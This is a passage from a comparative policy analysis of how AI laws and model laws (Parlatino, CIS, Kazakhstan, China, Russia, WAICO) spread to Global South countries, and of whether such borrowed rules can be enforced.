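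Other similarities are weaker evidence that the Mercosur drafters used Parlatino's text. The ten principles in Article 4 of the recommendation have the same titles and order as UNESCO's, but Parlatino also reproduces UNESCO's list, so the drafters could have used either text.

The Mercosur Parliament left out Parlatino's strongest provisions. Its recommendation includes no right to compensation, and it replaces the right to human review with a principle that critical decisions should not be left completely to AI. It is firmer on health care, where humans must make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

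The dates and contents of national laws and bills rule out much of the influence Parlatino's model law could have had on them. Brazil's original AI bill and Peru's 2023 law are older than the model law. The model law has no risk categories, so those in Chile's bill, Colombia's bill and Peru's 2025 regulation cannot have come from it.

Future copying from Parlatino's model law should be easy to recognise. Its list of the regulator's functions skips from 7.5 to 7.7, and a bill with the same gap would almost certainly derive from it. The rights it takes from the Deusto declaration would be weaker evidence, since a drafter could take them from Deusto directly.

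The lack of uptake is not very surprising, because the text contains hardly any duties for a ministry that wants to regulate companies to copy. Its stated purpose is only to give legislators basic material for making up their own minds, and it may have done that without any bill showing its influence.

### The CIS text and its European parts

Work on the CIS model law began on 24 April 2023, ten days after general guidelines on AI regulation were adopted, when the CIS assembly's secretariat contracted the United Institute of Informatics Problems, part of the National Academy of Sciences of Belarus. A year later, eight scientists and lawyers described the plan in *Basic Provisions of the Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (Ablomeiko, Ablomeiko and colleagues, 2024). They proposed nine chapters covering everything from research to the end of a system's service life.

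Their paper cites only three works: an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, an academic article on robot law and an online legal guide to South Korea. The guide explains why the paper's passage on the legal problems of AI mentions the independence of the national statistics office and a government promise to open up public data. Both are South Korean matters, but the paper doesn't identify them as such.

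The EU clearly influenced the model law, although it is not among the cited sources. One aim of the law was a single market for safe and trustworthy AI systems, almost the same aim as in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. That aim suits the EU better than the CIS, whose members have a free-trade agreement but no single market.

The risk categories are European too. Tereschenko and Tokolov (2025), in *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies*, analysed the draft shortly before its adoption. The draft had four levels of risk, with banned systems at the top, and its high-risk list covered the same eight areas as the EU's. The first item on the list was critical infrastructure that can put people's life and health at risk. That description appears in the Commission's public explanations of the Act but not in the Act's own list, so the drafters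 may have worked partly from a summary, as in Chile.

The draft was wider than the Act in that it covered research, which the EU largely exempts, though both left out military AI. It also gave researchers, developers, producers and funders a single list of duties without dividing them up, which makes those duties hard to enforce against any of them. Tereschenko and Tokolov object that somebody who only pays for research cannot manage risks at every stage of a system's life.

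IPA CIS's *Ethical Standards, Implementation in Economy, Safety of Use* (2025) reports that parliamentarians from eight countries attended the committee meeting that approved the draft in March 2025, and that the text took account of comments from national parliaments. That is more official involvement than Jamil found behind most of the ITU's cybercrime texts. The full assembly adopted the law on 18 April.

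### Liability without fault

The CIS law differs most from the EU's Act in its rules on compensation. Under Article 15 of the adopted version, according to Bogustov's *Trends in the Development of Tort Law* (2026), a person harmed by a high-risk system does not have to prove fault. The owner, the developer and the operator are jointly liable, so the victim does not have to work out which of them made the mistake. The same applies when several AI systems cause the damage together. Article 36 calls for compulsory insurance for high-risk activities, so that there is money to pay claims.

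Bogustov, a Belarusian lawyer, argues that none of this is new, because post-Soviet civil codes already impose liability without fault for "sources of increased danger" such as cars. The model law in effect adds high-risk AI to these sources. A European classification thus decides which systems fall under an older local rule. The rule also had a European precedent. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI liable without fault, hold them jointly liable if there were several, and require them to carry insurance. The EU never adopted it, but the CIS drafters could have read it. Unlike the Parliament's text, theirs names owners and developers as well as operators.

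Article 27 of the CIS law requires developers to label AI-generated content clearly. The 2024 outline provided for human oversight throughout a system's life and for an authorised body to check decisions made by AI. The assembly's 2023 guidelines also recommended a "red button" for stopping AI products in an emergency.

None of the article headings in the outline mentions general-purpose models or tests for dangerous abilities. The closest provision to incident reporting is in another CIS model law, on digital health care, under which a public body must monitor medical AI by recording unwanted responses and events that endanger patients or staff.

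### Did Kazakhstan use the CIS text?

The Belarusian institute UIIP announced that the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly would send its model AI law to member parliaments "for implementation in the national legislation" (UIIP NAS of Belarus' *Model Law "On Artificial Intelligence Technologies" Adopted by the CIS Interparliamentary Assembly* (2025)). Kazakhstan passed an AI law seven months later, on 17 November 2025. Members of its parliament had attended the meeting that approved the CIS draft, so they had access to the text.

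The best evidence of a link is the definition of AI. An undated earlier draft, the Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Жасанды интеллект туралы* ("On Artificial Intelligence"), described AI as something that can imitate or exceed human cognitive functions. By September 2025 the definition had a new ending, about results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual activity. In the Russian version published by the lower house, the Mazhilis' *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025), this ending shares ten consecutive words with the CIS law. The final law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the new ending.

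The ten shared words also appear in Russia's national AI strategy, which the president approved in 2019 and revised in 2024. This common source makes the overlap weaker evidence of copying than it would normally be.

| Text | What AI is | Its results compared with those of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's strategy (2019) | A set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions, including self-learning | At least comparable |
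| Russia's strategy, revised (February 2024) | The same, without self-learning | Comparable or better |
| Uzbekistan's strategy (October 2024) | Nearly the same as Russia's 2019 text, with self-learning | Comparable |
| CIS model law (April 2025) | Nearly the same as Russia's revised text | Comparable or better |
| Kazakhstan's law (November 2025) | A functional ability to imitate human cognitive functions | Comparable or better |

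The CIS drafters almost certainly started from Russia's revised definition. Uzbekistan's strategy is older than the model law and closer to Russia's original version, so Uzbekistan probably borrowed from Russia directly. Kazakhstan could have taken the ending of its definition from either the model law or Russia's strategy. Russia's AI law dates only from 2026, but Kazakhstan's drafters work partly in Russian and could easily have read the Russian strategy.

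Labelling doesn't settle the question either. Kazakhstan requires AI-generated images, video, audio and text to carry a machine-readable mark and a visible notice, according to the law firm Unicase. The CIS law also requires labels, but the machine-readable mark is a feature of the EU's Act. Other parts of Kazakhstan's law look local. The law defines a "data library" as a collection of data suitable for training AI models, for example, and classifies AI systems by how autonomously they work, which the EU's Act does not do.

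Article 15 of the CIS law, on liability, would be a much better test of CIS influence than the definition. A national law that named owners, developers and operators together as liable and also required insurance would probably have drawn on the CIS text, because neither the EU's Act nor Russia's strategy has such a rule, and the European Parliament's 2020 draft placed liability on operators alone. At present the case for CIS influence on Kazakhstan rests on the definition, the labels and the timing, which are not enough to prove it.

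### Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and a second model law

There is even less evidence for the other members. In early 2025 Tereschenko and Tokolov found no comprehensive AI law anywhere in the CIS. Kyrgyzstan's main reference to AI was in a 2022 law that classed it as a creative industry, alongside programming and robotics. It has since included some AI rules in a general Digital Code. Uzbekistan promised in its strategy to introduce new legislation based on international experience.

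Belarus is the country most likely to reuse the model law, because Belarusian specialists wrote it. One of the eight, Mikhaleva, also worked at the national centre that prepares Belarusian legislation. But there is no evidence yet that any bill from Belarus, Kyrgyzstan or Uzbekistan uses the model law's wording. This may be because the model law is less than two years old and laws take time to pass.

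These countries may soon have two model laws to choose from. The parliamentary assembly of the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led military alliance whose members all belong to the CIS, plans its own. It has already issued recommendations on AI legislation, in which it noted that Belarus's information law had no provisions specifically on AI. A second model law could be useful if it covered the military systems that the CIS draft left out. But if it regulated the same systems using different definitions, national laws in the region could diverge, as data protection laws did in Africa partly because of competing regional texts.

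### Why the African Union and ASEAN chose guidance

The African Union and ASEAN have not offered their members a model AI law. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, and the African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy that July.

The ASEAN guide is written mainly for companies. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centricity, and recommends that companies decide how closely people should supervise an AI system based on how likely and how serious any harm would be. A system that recommends films can run on its own, while one that helps to diagnose cancer should leave the decision to a doctor. The guide's four main headings, from internal governance to communication with customers, match those of a framework that Singapore first published in 2019. This is a clear case of borrowing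 within the region, although Singapore's framework was voluntary guidance, not a law.

The African strategy is a plan for governments that runs from 2025 to 2030. It gives as much attention to data, computing power, skills and investment as to risk. In the first two years, states are supposed to write national strategies and set up institutions to govern AI. A law on high-risk systems would normally come after that, because it needs an institution to enforce it.

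Institutional limits explain much of this choice. ASEAN works by consensus and avoids interfering in its members' affairs, so a detailed statute would need the agreement of governments as different as Singapore's and Laos's. The African Union can write binding treaties, but the Malabo Convention showed how slow that process is. Governments in both regions also want AI investment, and guidance is less likely to worry investors than bans and fines.

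But these limits can't be the whole explanation, because a model law doesn't bind anyone either, and the CIS produced one even though its members also have very different economies. The CIS had an assembly whose main job is writing model laws, and an institute under contract to draft this one. Southern Africa has a similar body, the SADC Parliamentary Forum, which was finalising its own model law on AI in 2025 even though the African Union had chosen a strategy instead. Whether a region gets a model law may depend less on its views about AI than on whether it has an organisation that routinely writes them.

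ASEAN's guidance on AI hasn't stopped its members from legislating. Vietnam passed its AI law less than two years after the ministers endorsed the guide, and took its definition of AI from South Korea. Malaysia is drafting a bill. Governments like these have used statutes from outside the region to cover what the guide did not.

One advantage of guidance for AI safety is that ministers can extend it quickly. In January 2025 ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI that covers incident reporting, independent testing and research on keeping advanced systems under control. Its nine headings come from another Singaporean framework, published eight months earlier. A regional model law could hardly have covered the same topics that fast, but no company in Southeast Asia has to follow the supplement.

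## Do Chinese and Russian AI rules spread through diplomacy?

There is little sign so far in other countries' AI laws that Chinese or Russian rules are spreading through diplomacy. Both countries' rules differ clearly from the EU's, so copies should be easy to recognise. China and Russia have both joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China created with the Global South in mind, but so far it has offered its members training and technology rather than rules.

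### What other countries could copy from China

China has no general AI law. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has instead issued separate measures for different kinds of AI, sometimes jointly with other ministries.

Since March 2022, companies have had to file certain recommendation algorithms with the regulator, such as those that choose the next video in an app. The duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means services that could change what many people think or get them to act together. Within ten working days of launch, the company must report the algorithm's type and purpose and submit its own assessment of it.

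Since August 2023, public generative AI services with the same capabilities have also needed a security assessment. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how to do one. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Formally, the company then only has to file its model, but in practice it cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

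China also requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from producing material that incites people to subvert state power. Many of the test questions therefore concern politics, though others cover discrimination, trade secrets and privacy.

Another government could copy the content duty in one sentence by replacing socialist values with its own. To make companies file their algorithms, it would need little more than a form and a database. The security assessment would be the hardest to copy, because the regulator needs engineers who can judge the quality of a company's tests.

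### Russia's "sovereign" and "national" models

The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, passed a law on large general-purpose models on 8 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026), a Russian company must develop a "sovereign" model, control it throughout its life and run it in Russian data centres. A "national" model must also come from a Russian company but may include foreign open-source components. This second category is useful to Russian developers that already build on foreign models, such as T-Bank, which based its T-Pro model on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen.

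Sovereign and national models must both comply with Russian law and with the country's "traditional moral and spiritual values". Their developers get access to state data for training. The government may require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only these models, so the law protects Russian companies from foreign competition as well as controlling what their models produce.

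Most of the law took effect in September 2026, but the rules on the two kinds of model and on developers' duties start in March 2027. Existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia.

The duty to respect traditional values resembles China's duty to uphold socialist values, and Russian drafters may well have known the Chinese rule. The wording is Russian, though. A presidential decree of November 2022 made protecting "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" official policy nine months before China's generative AI rules took effect.

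### Matches in other countries' laws

The best sign that a government had copied China's rules would be the phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation, which is unusual and has no equivalent in the EU's AI Act. The best sign of copying from Russia would be a distinction between "sovereign" and "national" models that allows foreign open-source components only in national ones. The word "sovereign" alone would not be evidence of copying, since governments from France to India use it for their AI plans.

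Published accounts of the AI laws and bills in Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru mention neither marker. A word search of the original texts would be a stricter test. The closest matches are looser:

| Feature | Closest match elsewhere | Why it is weak evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Filing recommendation algorithms (China, 2022) | Russia's 2023 law on recommendation systems makes platforms publish how these work and lets the regulator demand details | It requires no filing at launch, and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 also makes platforms explain their recommendations |
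| Security assessment of generative AI (China, 2023) | Vietnam's AI law makes providers notify a ministry of medium- and high-risk systems before use | The EU also requires checks and registration before the sale of many high-risk systems |
| Official values in AI output (China, 2023) | Russia's 2026 law | The phrase comes from earlier Russian policy |
| "Sovereign" and "national" models (Russia, 2026) | None known | Kazakhstan's and Vietnam's laws are older than Russia's |

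Governments can also arrive at rules that resemble China's on their own. In March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to the public. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected. Nothing suggests that India took the idea from China, and relations between the two countries were poor at the time.

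Practical obstacles probably explain part of the lack of copies. Unlike the EU's Act, China's rules are spread across several measures, the official texts are in Chinese, and the rules are written for a country whose internet regulator has offices in every province. Officials across Central Asia can read Russia's law in Russian, but it is only five months old.

### Who has joined the World AI Cooperation Organization?

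China proposed WAICO at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Belarus and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Neither source names the United States or any EU member.

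The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Evidently, many governments attended without signing.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). That brought the total to 37, but in November EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gave the number of founding members as 38, a figure that Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) attributes to a foreign ministry spokesman. Either another country signed later or the ministry's first count left out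 China. A later signing is more likely, because Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes China among the original 29.

Countries that sign the WAICO agreement must still approve it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and EconoTimes describes China as the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the news agency Tatar-inform. WAICO was still preparing for full operation in November.

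### Can WAICO write rules?

Xinhua reported in July that WAICO's founding agreement covers its aims, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. According to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, the draft that Kazakhstan published before signing described joint work on AI governance, standardisation and safe development for civilian purposes only.

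None of these accounts mentions WAICO having the power to pass binding rules or write model laws. Xinhua calls it a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some limits, but the message to hesitant governments is that they can join without changing their laws.

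Chinese rules could still enter those laws through standards. Peru's regulation already relies on an international standard for managing AI, and a WAICO member could likewise refer to a common WAICO standard with one line in a national law. If that standard were based on China's standard for generative AI, each country would have to replace the test questions about socialist values but could keep the testing method, including the minimum of 2,000 questions and the 90% and 95% pass marks. Those numbers would make the Chinese source easy to trace.

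China would have more control over such a text than Russia had over the UN cybercrime convention, because the Western governments that shaped that treaty are not among WAICO's known members. Their absence would also limit the text's appeal, because a Brazilian or Indonesian company that sells in Europe must already meet EU rules and would not want its own government to adopt a conflicting standard.

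### What China has promised members and other developing countries

Xinhua lists training, technical cooperation and joint research as WAICO's first priority. The second is matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and the third is supporting the UN's role in AI governance. The list doesn't include writing laws, but it does include "policy exchange", through which officials can easily pass on draft laws.

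At the conference, President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He offered cooperation centres with regional groups including ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League, and an AI system for early weather warnings in 30 countries.

The training places come to 1,000 a year. If they were divided evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each country would get seven or eight. That is a tiny number for an industry, but it could matter a great deal to a ministry where two or three people draft all the digital laws. The effect on those laws would also depend on the courses, since an official who spends a month with the Cyberspace Administration might come home with a draft law,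 while an engineer who spends it learning to adapt a Chinese model is unlikely to.

### BRICS, UNESCO and the UN

Other diplomatic channels also carry AI policy to the Global South, and China and Russia take part in all of them.

| Channel | What it can carry | What it has carried so far |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Technical standards, training, technology | A founding agreement; the training is still mostly a promise |
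| BRICS | Shared positions for UN negotiations and votes | A leaders' statement on AI governance in July 2025 |
| UNESCO's readiness assessments | A list of gaps in a country's laws and institutions | Country reports, some followed by plans for AI bills |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Evidence about AI, contacts, later resolutions | A preliminary report and a first meeting in July 2026 |

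BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and, since January 2025, Indonesia. In Rio de Janeiro, its leaders issued a statement on AI that puts the UN at the centre of AI governance and supports open-source AI and help for developing countries. It also defends each country's right to set its own rules, so it gives members no common model to adopt.

One theme of the BRICS text probably came from Brazil, which chaired the group that year. A draft that Reuters saw before the summit called for limits on excessive data collection by AI and for ways of paying fairly for data. Brazil's Senate had passed an AI bill with a duty to pay for copyrighted material seven months before the summit. Brazil most likely took this domestic demand to BRICS, where China and Russia then signed a text that reflected it.

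UNESCO's assessments come closest to influencing laws, because they recommend legal changes. Malawi's assessment came before its AI bill. Kazakhstan's foreign ministry and UNESCO launched theirs after the country's AI law, as part of its official year of AI in 2026, according to the Kazakh government's *Kazakhstan Implements UNESCO Best International Practices in Artificial Intelligence*. The results could therefore shape amendments to Kazakhstan's law but not the original text. The assessments use UNESCO's recommendation as their benchmark, which Russia and China both endorsed in 2021 and which contains neither country's distinctive duties.

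A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty members and summarises evidence without telling governments what to do. In its preliminary report of July 2026, it promised to assess the data without undue optimism or pessimism. A ministry could use its findings to decide which risks need a law, but would need another source for the law's wording.

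A country's support for a UN resolution is weak evidence of whose AI rules it prefers. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on building AI capacity in developing countries. Both passed without a vote and had more than 120 sponsors each, and China and the United States sponsored each other's resolutions.

### Brazil as a test

There is no sign that WAICO membership has moved Brazil's AI bill towards Chinese rules. The Senate passed the bill, which drew mainly on a European draft, before China proposed WAICO. The Chamber of Deputies has since had time to add a duty to file algorithms or to assess political content before launch, but it does not appear to have done so.

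Brazil has publicly sought China's advice on digital platforms. In May 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said in Beijing that he had asked Xi to send someone he trusted to discuss them, especially TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese. But the main platform law that Brazil passed that year, on protecting children online, was already before Congress, and it dealt with parental supervision and harmful content rather than loyalty to the state.

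Chinese investment is easier to find. In 2025, TikTok announced a very large data centre in Brazil's north-eastern state of Ceará. Brazil can accept such projects and join WAICO without changing its AI bill. Its Congress, which approves the country's treaties, still has to approve WAICO membership.

### Indonesia as a test

Indonesia's government already controls online content quite tightly, which might make Chinese influence seem more likely there, but these controls have older, domestic roots. A 2020 regulation required online services to register with the communications ministry and remove prohibited content within 24 hours, or four hours in urgent cases. The government enforced it in 2022 by briefly blocking PayPal and the games shop Steam, which had not registered. In January 2026, the government temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexual deepfakes.

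These rules require companies to register, while China's also require the registration of algorithms. If Indonesia started to register AI models too, it could be extending its own system. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy already called for AI ethics to reflect Pancasila, the five principles of the Indonesian state. A future requirement for chatbots to respect Pancasila would resemble China's requirement on socialist values, but the resemblance alone would not show that China was the source.

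Indonesia has mostly used soft law for AI itself. It issued ethical guidance in 2023 and published a draft roadmap in August 2025, and it plans to issue presidential regulations on both subjects. Its data protection law follows the European model. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed the WAICO agreement, coordinates economic policy. He also leads Indonesia's application to join the OECD, which will compare the country's policies with its own standards, including those on AI. His role suggests that Indonesia saw WAICO mainly as an economic opportunity.

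### Does China export its regulatory model?

Kazakhstan gives the clearest evidence that governments join such bodies to widen their options. On 25 June 2026 its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was in Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, 2026). He also signed a joint statement that favours "pro-innovation regulation" (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

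The country's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has been just as flexible. At the Shanghai conference he praised China's leadership and predicted that WAICO could become a leading institution on AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He has also proposed a "Washington model" for international AI regulation, with talks under the UN, as the Kazakh newspaper Ak Zhaiyk reported.

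Kazakhstan said it joined WAICO to gain access to good practice and training and to narrow its technological gap. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 July, the day before the signing. The ministry expected no negative legal consequences, Elgeldina reports. This suggests that the government did not plan to rewrite its AI law, which it had passed eight months earlier, along Chinese lines. But the ministry expects WAICO to develop common approaches to safe and ethical AI, according to Kazakhstan Today, so it has not ruled out shared rules later.

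There is therefore little evidence so far that China exports its AI rules through WAICO. But WAICO is less than five months old, and most of the laws available for comparison predate it. An organisation that trains officials and writes standards would also need years to influence legislation. The evidence is strong only against the claim that countries join because they have already accepted China's model, since Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan all joined with other models in place or in preparation.

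Chinese rules can also reach people abroad through products, much as European ones do when companies apply them worldwide. In a 2021 article, the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz called China's influence on data governance the "Beijing Effect" and argued that it works largely through the companies that build digital infrastructure abroad. Chinese AI models may be a stronger example, because their developers train them to satisfy China's content rules. The free version of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre wherever people ran it.

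A school that uses such a model gets some of China's content rules even if its own parliament has never discussed them. But a skilled user can remove these rules, as the American company Perplexity did when it retrained R1 within weeks and published a version that answered the questions. A ministry that receives a Chinese model through a WAICO project could do the same if it had the engineers. If not, it could at least test the model on its country's history and politics before putting it into schools.

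## Are borrowed AI rules enforced, and do they fit?

Most AI rules in the Global South are soft law, which nobody can enforce. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and territories. An expert on each country answered up to 382 questions using public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025, and reviewers checked the answers. Seventeen of the index's indicators each measure government policy in one area, such as children's rights, safety or labour protection. A country counts as covering an area if it has adopted at least one law, strategy or guideline that deals with it.

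The comparison with the 2024 first edition uses the 130 countries that appear in both. The index defines the Global South using a UN list of developing economies, which includes China and Singapore.

| Measure | Global South | Global North |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of areas covered, first edition | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Average number of areas covered, second edition | 4.7 | 11.1 |
| Covered areas with a binding rule | 22% | 58% |
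| Covered areas with evidence of implementation | 45% | 66% |
| Gains in enforceability between editions | 9 | 67 |

The average country in the Global South added coverage in about two areas and the average one in the Global North in about three, so the gap between them widened. Coverage grew by a larger percentage in the South (83%, compared with 35% in the North) because southern countries started from so little. The average southern country now has a binding rule in roughly one area out of 17, compared with six in the North.

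### What counts as enforceable

Adams and colleagues count a rule as enforceable if it is legally binding, whether or not anyone has enforced it. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains, although its duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect when data collection ended. Without those 51, the Global South's share of the gains would rise from 12% to 36%, which is still low for a group that makes up nearly three-quarters of the countries.

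The figure of nine southern gains is also puzzling, because Adams and colleagues credit Peru's 2025 regulation alone with binding rules in 13 areas. Unless the first edition had already counted Peru's short 2023 law in several of these areas, a "gain" must mean something narrower than a new binding rule. It may mean only a binding rule that replaced a voluntary one, which would exclude areas that had no rule before. In that case, nine understates how much new binding law the Global South has.

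Some of the binding rules on AI are in laws that are not specific to AI. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people ask for human intervention in a fully automated decision, express their views and contest the result. The GDPR lists the same three rights in the same order, so Ethiopia probably borrowed its binding rule on AI from EU privacy law. The Kyrgyz Digital Code of 2025 lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or court.

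The implementation figures don't measure enforcement either. Training courses and workshops count as implementation, and 70 countries had them, but only 28 had an independent oversight body. The experts could also have missed a regulator that publishes little. Governments are least willing to regulate themselves. Only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the lowest figure for any of the 17 areas.

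The index can show that southern countries have few binding AI rules and weak institutions, but it does not record where a rule came from, so it cannot show that borrowed rules work worse than local ones.

### Indonesia's missing institutions

Chowdhury and Das (2026), former civil servants from Bangladesh who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, describe the same gap between rules and enforcement in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. One of their examples is Indonesia, whose 2020 AI strategy covers five sectors and runs until 2045. The strategy called for an AI ethics council, which still did not exist in April 2026. In 2024 the country suffered a major breach of its national data centre while it was introducing facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework.

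Indonesia's newer rules have also been slow to arrive. In February 2026, the government was close to finalising a presidential regulation on AI ethics, but experts warned that its risk definitions were unclear and that nobody had settled who would enforce it (Kuniawan, 2026, *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities*). Seven months later, a deputy minister said the government was still preparing its AI ethics rules (Antara News, 2026, *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change*).

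That month, The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that executive orders and decrees were not enough for such a consequential technology. A statute might not be enough either. Indonesia has had a data protection law since 2022, but a joint report by its digital ministry and the United Kingdom found enforcement still weak in July 2025, according to The Star's *Regulatory gaps in AI adoption* (2025).

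A lack of staff and money is the more likely problem. The interview study *An Ambitious Artificial Intelligence Policy in a Decentralised Governance System* found that local governments in Jakarta, Central Java and East Java were struggling to carry out the central government's AI plans with limited resources. The telecoms analyst Heru Sutadi thinks Indonesia's principles match global trends but that the country needs stronger technical standards, audits and talent (Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026)).

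Indonesia has fallen behind its own plans, but this is poor evidence against copying the EU, because Indonesia hasn't done so. *Building trust in the algorithm*, a guide by the law firm ABNR, notes that the country has no law specifically on AI and relies on general ones. In *Consolidation Without Completion*, Putra describes its government as preferring a flexible approach over the EU's heavy sanctions.

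Chowdhury and Das's other main examples are also policies or strategies, although the paper's title refers to "laws". Rwanda's AI policy needs an estimated $76.5 million over five years, but by 2023 the country had raised $1.2 million, less than 2%. Bangladesh's 2026 policy, which is more European in style, proposes seven regulatory bodies and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems. However, Chowdhury and Das expect its data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan, most without a background in machine learning.

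Rich countries are late in appointing regulators too. Only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the AI Act's deadline of August 2025. But the EU has an AI Office of about 140 people and long-established national regulators, so a delay there does less damage.

### The case against copying the EU

The technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u want African countries to have AI laws, but not copies of Europe's. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), they object that governments are adding new laws before enforcing old ones, such as data protection laws whose regulators lack money or don't yet exist. They also object that AI bills in Kenya and now Ethiopia adopt the EU's risk-based approach, which they consider suited to mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and people who know their rights.

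They would first ask how companies and governments actually use AI in Africa, who controls the data and who suffers when a system fails. The answers could change what a law contains. Yilma and Mutung'u note, for instance, that automated content moderation works poorly in African languages. Adams and colleagues describe a 2025 safety exercise in Singapore that tested AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages and found weaker safeguards in regional languages than in English.

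The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require testing a model's safety in each language its users speak, and Adams and colleagues did not count it as covering linguistic diversity. A close copy would therefore not address a problem that matters more in Nigeria or Indonesia than in most of Europe. It would also do nothing for the low-paid workers who label training data, many of them in Africa and Asia.

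It is harder to show that a poor fit causes weak enforcement. Yilma and Mutung'u say only that poor fit may explain the enforcement record of data protection laws. A shortage of money also explains that record, and it would hold back a home-grown law too. A better test would compare how well the same underfunded regulator enforces a borrowed duty and a local one. The criticism that Colombia's bill borrows a design without the institutions behind it has the same weakness, since a Colombian design would also need institutions.

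The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, opposes copying for a different reason. It favours light rules that promote innovation, and calls the spread of EU digital law "regulatory imperialism". Its best evidence concerns regulators. Kenya's data protection authority reported a resource gap of 76% under its 2022–2025 plan. Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and imposed no fines, which suggests that paperwork took time it could have spent on investigations.

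The Center's economic evidence is weaker. Many of its cost figures, such as an average 8.1% fall in profits after the GDPR, come from European companies. It links data restrictions to a 7.8% drop in Indonesia's gross output between 2013 and 2018, but those years predate the country's GDPR-style law. It also treats the GDPR as a data localisation law, although the GDPR restricts transfers abroad without requiring companies to store data in Europe.

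A government that rejects the European text may also end up borrowing from a company. Chowdhury and Das report that a Google document recommending cloud services guided Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that Google put $2.1 million into developing the strategy.

### The case for copying

Copying a text saves a small ministry drafting time and gives a small regulator free guidance, commentary and, eventually, court rulings. This is a good argument for copying definitions and procedures, but a weaker one for copying duties that need specialist staff, because the government saves on drafting only once and then pays for enforcement every year.

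Trade is another reason. The Center for Data Innovation cites a study in which countries with EU adequacy decisions saw digital trade grow by up to 14%. The AI Act offers no such decision, so the gain for AI is smaller. A Kenyan company that already has to follow the Act to sell in Europe could reuse its documents at home, but a company that sells only in Kenya would only have more work.

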